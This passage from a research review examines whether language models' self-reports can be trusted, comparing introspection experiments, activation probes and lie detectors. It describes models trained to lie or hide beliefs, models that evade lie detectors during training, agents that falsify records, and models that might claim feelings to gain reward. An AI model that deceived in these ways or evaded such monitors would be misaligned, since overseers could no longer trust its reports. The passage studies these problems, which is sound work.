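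They also concede that, for any given injection, some prompt could probably produce nearly the same activations. A system with only its activations to go on could not tell the two cases apart, so a perfect score may be impossible. But the models scored much lower than this limit would explain, since the strange text was plainly visible in the prompt.

### A circuit for saying "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B to find out how it detects injections. They describe a two-stage process. In earlier layers, just after the injection, a very large number of "evidence carriers" each respond to a change in a particular direction. In later layers, "gate" features push the model towards answering "no". When enough evidence carriers respond, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

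To test this, the researchers injected a concept but reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection. The model then reported a thought in 10% of trials instead of 40%. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming the concept when the researchers began the model's answer with "yes". This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification are largely separate.

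Macar and colleagues also argue against the idea that some vectors simply point towards "yes". If that were so, reversing a vector that produced a "yes" should produce a "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two as a vector. In 23% of the pairs, both this vector and its opposite led the model to report a thought. This rules out a push in a single direction, but any large disturbance might still make a confident "no" less certain, perhaps by suppressing gates that favour "no". Researchers could check whether the same gates also weaken when an injected model answers that the Earth is not flat.

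How often Gemma reports a thought depends heavily on its training. Before it was trained to act as an assistant, it reported a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Afterwards it made no false reports but missed most injections. Macar and colleagues suspected that training had taught it to deny having thoughts, so they removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. At one removal strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

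A change in the threshold for saying "yes", like the one Phillips proposes for blindsight, would explain these figures. On the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the rise in detection implies that the threshold fell by about 1.6 standard deviations. Given a fall of that size, the later false-alarm rate of 7.3% implies an original rate of about 0.1%, which fits the observed zero. The model would have had the same information throughout and become more likely to report it.

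The researchers then trained a single fixed vector that improved the model's reports when they added it in every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. They think it mostly makes the model more assertive. A lower threshold for answering "yes" could raise detection this much without false alarms only if the model's activations already distinguished injections from ordinary trials very well. Either way, a model that answers "no" may have the information it would need to answer "yes".

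### Learning labels computed from the model's own activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used a different approach, based on neurofeedback in people. The researchers ran a model on sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour and chose one direction in its activation space. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence and labelled the sentence 1 or 0 according to where the average lay along that direction. Then they showed the model many sentences with their labels and asked it to label a new one.

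The labels came from the model's own activations, so accurate answers might show that it can monitor them. Accuracy improved with more examples and was highest for the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. It was lower for directions that accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can report on only a small part of what happens inside them. They did not claim to have shown an ability beyond ordinary learning from examples.

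The difficulty is that a person could also do well without seeing the activations. If most sentences labelled 1 describe cruelty, anyone can guess the label for a new cruel sentence. Singh and colleagues tested this with two controls. First, they shuffled the moral labels before using them to choose a direction. The new direction was still a property of the activations, but it no longer matched an obvious difference in meaning. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

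Their other control used the directions along which the activations varied most. A simple classifier that saw only the numbers representing the input words, before the network had processed them, predicted the labels about as well as the model did. This is the same kind of comparison that Nisbett and Wilson made with outsiders. The model's success is therefore no evidence that it used anything other than the words, though it may have. The shuffled labels are also a hard test, since a person who can report her mood presumably could not report the activity of an arbitrary combination of her neurons.

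Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, combined feedback with injection. Their feedback labels recorded how strongly a model's activations favoured, for example, a false answer in the prompt over the answer the model had learned. When they injected a state that encoded the false answer and left the text unchanged, the model's predicted labels shifted. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows only that the state affects the model's output, as many internal states do.

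Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to *change* their activations, and reported some success. But a model can do this by writing, or preparing to write, a kinder sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, prevented this by having the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 rounds. After each round, the model received a score computed from its activations. Like the volunteers who enlarged a disc by producing a snake pattern, it was not told what the score measured. The effects were small and inconsistent across four models. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) later found small but significant control in three of ten models. People in neurofeedback experiments often practise for days, during which their brains can change, whereas these models could learn only from the conversation.

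### Three standards for introspection

Researchers who accept all these results can still disagree about whether models introspect, because they set different standards for introspection. The most lenient standard requires a report to be accurate and partly caused by the internal state it describes. Lindsey attributes a definition of this kind to Comșa and Shanahan. In concept injection experiments, a model's report meets this standard when it correctly identifies a thought, since the report depends on the injected vector. But *Introspection or entropy?* points out that a thermometer meets it too, because its reading is accurate and depends on the state of its sensor.

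A stricter standard requires the model to have better access to its state than an outsider has. Aoki and colleagues describe a case that fails this standard. A language model can often report its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But when researchers ask for a "crazy" sentence, the model tends to report a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model that reads the same text guesses just as well. The feedback experiments have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection meets the standard, because nobody could detect it from the prompt. But that holds only if the outsider sees only text, since a researcher who can read the activations could find the injected vector far more reliably than the model does.

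Singh and colleagues think even this is not enough. A model also uses its own activations when it classifies a film review as positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They require a separate process that takes another of the model's computations as its input. Answers alone cannot establish that such a process exists, so researchers would need to show, for example, that they can disrupt the model's reports about a task without disrupting the task. The surgical study that compared premotor cortex with the touch area offers roughly this kind of evidence in people, since stimulating either area stopped the hand, but stimulating only one of them removed awareness of it.

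Lindsey also requires the model to represent the fact that it has a certain thought before it reports the thought, but acknowledges he has not shown this directly. The circuit in Gemma is the best candidate so far for a separate monitoring process. But it may respond to anything unusual, including strange text, in which case it would be an ordinary part of how the model processes text. Running Singh's odd prompts through Gemma and checking how the gates respond would help distinguish these possibilities.

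Someone who only wants to know whether to believe a model can leave this question open, because she needs to know how often its reports are right. These experiments measured that for states researchers had planted, often at the layers and strengths that worked best. Lindsey points out that models never encounter injection during training, so their reports about states that arise naturally could be either more accurate or less accurate.

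## Which ways of settling a conflict carry over to trained networks

When a decoder's output conflicted with a person's report, researchers had six main ways of deciding between them, and each worked only under certain conditions. Networks meet some of those conditions far better than people do but hardly meet others.

### Checking both sources against a known state

Kamitani and Tong could check their decoder because they had told subjects which grating to attend to and had some evidence that the subjects obeyed. Experimenters could check the lucid dreamer's answer to "8 minus 6" because they knew the right answer. Settling a conflict this way requires ground truth about the subject's state.

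Researchers can set a network's state directly by changing its activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares real interventions with sham ones in eight open models. The models' reports distinguished the two no better than chance (50%), while linear probes on the same activations reached accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. When reports are no better than chance, their disagreement with a probe is no reason to trust the probe less, so for interventions like these it makes sense to believe the probe.

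The comparison slightly favours the probes, which were trained on labelled examples of the intervention. In one small Qwen model, the yes/no answers were exactly at chance, but the model's confidence in them carried some information about whether an intervention had occurred. Asking differently might therefore recover some of the information missing from the yes/no answers.

Beliefs are harder to train into a model. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. But it may have come to believe the claim, or have learned only to produce those words on cue. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.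 Just as a surgeon knows where the current went, the researcher knows what training she applied, but she does not know what state it produced.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models for which there was better evidence of a hidden belief. One had learned that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when she asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but when she asked whether it thought she was male or female, it replied that it had no information. The model stated the belief in its written reasoning both times. The translation is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a probe or on the model's description of itself.

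Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this approach. Showing that a model believes something it denies is already a kind of lie detection, so their test cases can include only lies that someone can detect in some setting. The method therefore carries over very well to planted vectors, but it carries over to beliefs only where the model's behaviour reveals them independently.

### Moving a decoder to a new condition

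Decoders trained on waking people worked during sleep because the dreaming brain apparently reuses some of the activity involved in seeing. A language model's weights stay the same throughout a conversation, so one might expect a direction in its activations to keep its meaning too.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a probe may not stay accurate as a conversation changes. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's output reversed too, and it classified incorrect answers as factual.

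The researchers trained a more robust probe on data that included opposite-day examples. Its classifications still reversed during a scripted conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god, but only for questions about the topic of the conversation. It continued to classify general science questions correctly, so someone who checked it only on those partway through would have wrongly concluded that it was still reliable.

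The model's own accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero over the same conversation. The probe and the answers would therefore mostly have agreed while both were wrong. Agreement was good evidence in the dream experiment because the two sources probably made independent mistakes, whereas here the conversation had shifted both.

Cross-decoding is easy to do in a network, but researchers can't assume that a probe trained in one context will work in another. They have to test it in the new context, using questions on the same topic whose answers they already know.

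### Counting what the decoder misses

Bodien and colleagues measured how often command-following tests fail by giving them to 112 patients who visibly responded to commands. Hospitals have few such patients, but a developer who wants to test a lie detector can produce thousands of known lies by instructing a model to tell them.

A probe can score well on one measure and still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on records of AI agents working under pressure. Its probe for falsification has an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one 97.9% of the time. But when the threshold allows false alarms on only 1% of neutral turns, the probe detects 18.9% of the runs that contain falsification, so its failure to flag a run is weak evidence that the run was honest.

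These probes also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash while it processed records of what another model, Gemini, had done. They may be good at recognising falsification in a record, but they can't show what was happening inside Gemini when it acted.

The method depends on the known positives resembling the unknown ones. Nobody could test this in unresponsive patients, but Cooney and colleagues tested one version of it in networks by comparing models told to lie with models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. For detectors that did not use the model's written reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies to 0.50–0.65 on trained ones.

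A miss rate measured on one kind of lie can be badly wrong for another. Cooney and colleagues add that researchers lack examples of the case that may matter most, a highly capable model with harmful aims of its own. Counting misses is still worthwhile, since a detector that fails on artificial cases is unlikely to be reliable on real ones.

### Misleading cues

Of the six methods, randomising misleading cues carries over best. Rebouillat and colleagues showed that random false feedback changed people's reports, but could not tell which reports it changed, because each participant saw only one display on each trial.

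With a network, a researcher can save a run just before the cue, continue one copy with a truthful cue and another with a false one, and compare the answers. If she has turned off randomness in the model's word choice and the answers differ, the cue must have changed that particular answer. In standard language models, later text does not alter the activations computed for earlier text, so both copies start from the same state.

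Experimenters also need to randomise other details of the question, such as the order of the possible answers. Singh and colleagues, who used strange statements in the prompt as misleading cues, found that models were often sensitive to this order.

This method measures only how much a report depends on the cue. A model that had learned a stock denial might repeat it despite every misleading cue, even if the denial were false.

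### Asking sooner

Dream reports become less reliable with delay because people forget, so researchers wake sleepers quickly or have lucid dreamers signal while still asleep. This helps only if asking the question leaves the reported state mostly unchanged.

In language models, asking immediately doesn't solve the problem, because the question itself is a large disturbance. In *Don't Ask*, the revised version of Martorell's study of mood ratings, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) report that a question about the length of the previous reply shifted the probe readings as much as a question about the model's mood. The median correlation between readings taken at the start of consecutive ordinary replies was 0.50, compared with 0.12 between an ordinary reply and an answer to the mood question.

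Forgetting also works differently in language models. A dreamer may lose a dream for good on waking, but a language model can draw on what it computed for earlier words as long as they remain in its context. It could in principle report a much earlier state accurately, but it is hard to get it to use that state instead of the one the question has just produced. Researchers can test whether it does by reading the activations before they ask, which is more useful than asking sooner.

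A verbaliser avoids the question, since it describes an activation that researchers have already saved. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this makes it unlike a person thinking aloud during a task, which is the situation that the psychologists Ericsson and Simon's framework for verbal reports covers. The person puts into words information she is using, whereas the verbaliser interprets a state another system has produced.

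### Giving the report the benefit of the doubt

Pain researchers trust patients' reports partly because patients learned to talk about pain by being in pain, and have bodies much like the researchers' own. A language model learned the same sentences from text written by people. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) see little reason to treat "I am in pain" from a current model as evidence of pain, because imitation would explain the sentence just as well.

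Later training can also influence what a model reports about itself. A company may reward its model for denying that it is conscious, or train a romantic chatbot to please its users, which could teach it to profess emotions. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found that the number of self-reports in its tests ranged from 10 to 1,142 across six models. It concludes that a model's style of reporting comes from its lineage and does not track its state. Measures computed from the models, such as how much 20 sampled answers to the same question varied, were better than self-reports at distinguishing failures to produce an answer from successes.

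The presumption in favour of reports therefore does not carry over. The opposite presumption, that whatever a model writes about itself is false, would be equally unjustified. A model can earn trust on one kind of question by answering it correctly when researchers are able to check. Until then, researchers could borrow a practice that Daniel Dennett called heterophenomenology, which treats a report as a text expressing what the subject believes about its own states and leaves open whether those beliefs are true. (Even this assumes that there is a subject with beliefs.)

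### How networks differ from brains

Researchers can record all of a trained network's activity, repeat a run exactly and set the network's internal state, which removes many practical problems that neuroscientists face. For example, when a decoder finds nothing in a brain scan, the scanner may have missed the signal. Recordings of a network are complete, so a probe that finds nothing means either that the information is absent or that the probe was applied in the wrong place or designed for the wrong form. These advantages help researchers build decoders and test causes, but they don't make the network's self-descriptions more accurate.

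Decoders are also harder to move between networks than between people. The pain signature worked on new people because human brains share a rough layout. Two language models may have different numbers of layers and activations, with no matching parts. Copies of the same model are more alike than any two people, but further training can make them differ. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow examples of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that separated true from false statements rotated by about 55 degrees after this training. The researchers trained a new probe for each altered model. The original probe gave similar or larger effects, but they could not have known that in advance.

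Training a network against a decoder can also make the decoder unreliable. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and a lie detector reads only the first. If developers penalise the model whenever the detector fires, the model may stop lying, or it may keep lying with the information moved to the second number. The detector stops firing in both cases. Both outcomes appear in the title of a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

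A model might have a reason to give a misleading report, whereas someone woken from a dream has no obvious one. Perez and Long suggest that a model trained to maximise a reward could claim to have feelings because the claim gets people to help it. The closest human case is someone claiming compensation for pain, where researchers must also consider that the report may be insincere.

It is also unclear whose state a model's report describes. Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, compares the report to the diary of a fictional character. The diary may read like introspection, but the character has no states to introspect, and the author's states differ from those in the diary. She argues that genuine introspection requires a persisting subject, which current models lack.

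Experiments can partly answer this question. Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, and a probe's readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. But when Sturgeon and colleagues prompted Llama to play historical figures such as Darwin, it made the claims those figures would have made, while the readings of its truth probe changed little.

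Some kinds of training changed the probe readings more than others. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, training on examples of a historical character's answers moved the relevant false claims by 0.05, while emergent misalignment moved false claims related to historical atrocities by 0.28. When the researchers challenged such claims, the models trained on characters' answers defended them 14% of the time and the misaligned models 56%. If a model states a claim in character but abandons it when challenged, and its probe readings hardly change, the claim is probably part of the role. This test concerns what the model treats as true, so it doesn't answer Zakharova's question about whether there is a subject.

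### A "deception" probe that fires on fiction

A decoder's label and a model's answer can also differ without either being wrong. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a standard deception probe as their baseline. In its training examples, a model was told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then given the start of the same factual sentence, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learned to detect which instruction the model had received. It flagged many harmless examples in which the model was writing fiction.

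Suppose a user asks for a story in which a smuggler tells a customs officer that her suitcase contains only clothes. The probe fires while the model writes the story. The user then asks the model whether it is deceiving her, and it says no.

The probe may be detecting make-believe, which resembles pretending to be a deceptive person. It may instead be detecting the smuggler's lie, or an attempt to mislead the user, such as by slipping a false claim about customs law into the story. The denial is false only if the model is misleading the user. As with stimulus labels in brain-reading experiments, the word "deception" came from the researchers' choice of training examples, and those examples do not show which of the three the probe detects.

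The researchers could separate the three readings by running the probe on four matched texts, after confirming that the model has learned the relevant facts. The table shows which texts should activate the probe under each reading.

| Text | Probe detects make-believe | Probe detects a lie described in the text | Probe detects misleading the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story in which nobody lies | Yes | No | No |
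| Story in which the smuggler lies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accurate news report of a smuggler's lie | No | Yes | No |
| False claim presented to the user as fact | No | No | Yes |

If the probe fires on both stories but on neither of the other texts, its output gives no reason to doubt the model's denial. If it fires only on the false claim, its response to the original story is a good reason to check that story for something the user might wrongly believe. The researchers could then subtract the probe's direction from the activations. If the direction represents misleading the user, this should reduce false claims without making the model worse at writing fiction.

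Real probes often fail tests of this kind. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther. One probe had an AUROC of 0.90 when the true replies came from an ordinary assistant, but only 0.33, worse than guessing, when the true and false replies followed the same instruction. In another test, the model was told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. Nearly all the existing probes tended to rate a wrong answer in square brackets as more truthful than a right answer in round ones. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually goes with honesty in training data.

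The researchers trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to give false answers, and it scored 0.98 on the role-play test. It had the most difficulty with fictional characters. One older probe passed all three known checks on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.17 on role-play, so passing those checks does not guarantee that a probe is reliable.

Even a perfect probe would not settle disagreements over what counts as deception. When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its claims as lies if the default assistant would contradict them, because the reader receives the same false information whatever the model's reason for writing it. Natarajan and colleagues say that developers would prefer a probe that ignores harmless role-play. A model that says "I'm not deceiving you, you asked for a flat-earther" is wrong by the first standard and may be right by the second.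 A formal definition of deception is among the things that He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) say researchers need to work out, and measuring activations cannot supply one.

### Overriding reports or training better ones

Some researchers would let internal evidence overrule a model's self-reports. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* concludes that methods relying on these reports need validating against an internal reference, "never against the model's own testimony". This position is strong for planted interventions and attractive when a model may be lying.

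How far a decoder can settle a conflict with a model's own report depends on how good the decoder is. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors can be one useful tool among several, from a "strong hope", that they can justify claims such as being 95% sure that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. A probe's output may therefore be a good reason to investigate a model's denial, but it is rarely enough to reject it.

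Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders is also a useful test for decoders. In *Knowing Without Naming*, probes could predict whether a model would fail to produce an answer, but the average failure rate of five other models on the same question was a better predictor. The probes may largely have detected that a question was hard, which depends on the question as much as on the model's state.

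Perez and Long propose improving the reports and using them as a second instrument. They would train a model to answer many questions about itself that researchers can check, such as how accurate it is on a certain topic, whether it can use the internet, or which part of the input most influenced its answer. They would hold back whole categories of question from training to see whether the ability generalises to them. If it does, they would ask the model about states researchers cannot check, such as preferences or pain.

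A model's answers could still come from text about AI in its training data. To control for this, Perez and Long would train a second version on similar questions that need no self-knowledge, then compare the odds that each version answers "yes" when asked whether it has the state. If the control answers "yes" 20% of the time and the version trained on questions about itself does so 50% of the time, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to even, a fourfold increase. They would treat this increase as evidence from introspection, provided the answers stayed consistent across different wordings and across models trained with small variations.

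Some evidence suggests that models can learn facts about themselves in this way. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and according to Singh and colleagues, they did so better than other models could. But Singh and colleagues warn that training may install a new mechanism for a specific task instead of a general ability to introspect. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters illustrate this risk, since they tended to report behaviours from their training even in models that lacked those behaviours.

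Perez and Long also note that training could create or remove the state in question. If developers reward a chatbot both for honesty and for saying it has preferences, it can satisfy both only by having preferences.

Perez and Long suggest that interpretability methods could both supply the correct answers to some training questions and corroborate the finished reports. But if researchers train a model to match a probe and then cite its agreement with that probe, they have learned only that the training worked. The pain decoders have the same circularity in reverse. To avoid it, researchers would need to keep some probes, or preferably some behavioural tests, out of the training. With that precaution, the two approaches are compatible, and each could expose errors in the other.

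This holds for claims about content, such as which concept a model is representing or whether it treats a statement as true. Claims about feeling are different, because researchers can check the answer to every question in the proposed training but cannot check the answer to "Are you in pain?" With people, scientists assume that others who resemble them and use the word "pain" in the same way usually feel something similar. Nobody has an equivalent reason to assume that a network that is accurate about its own abilities is also accurate about pain. A probe for pain would not help, because researchers would have to train it on text about pain, on instructions to express it, or on the reports they wanted to check.
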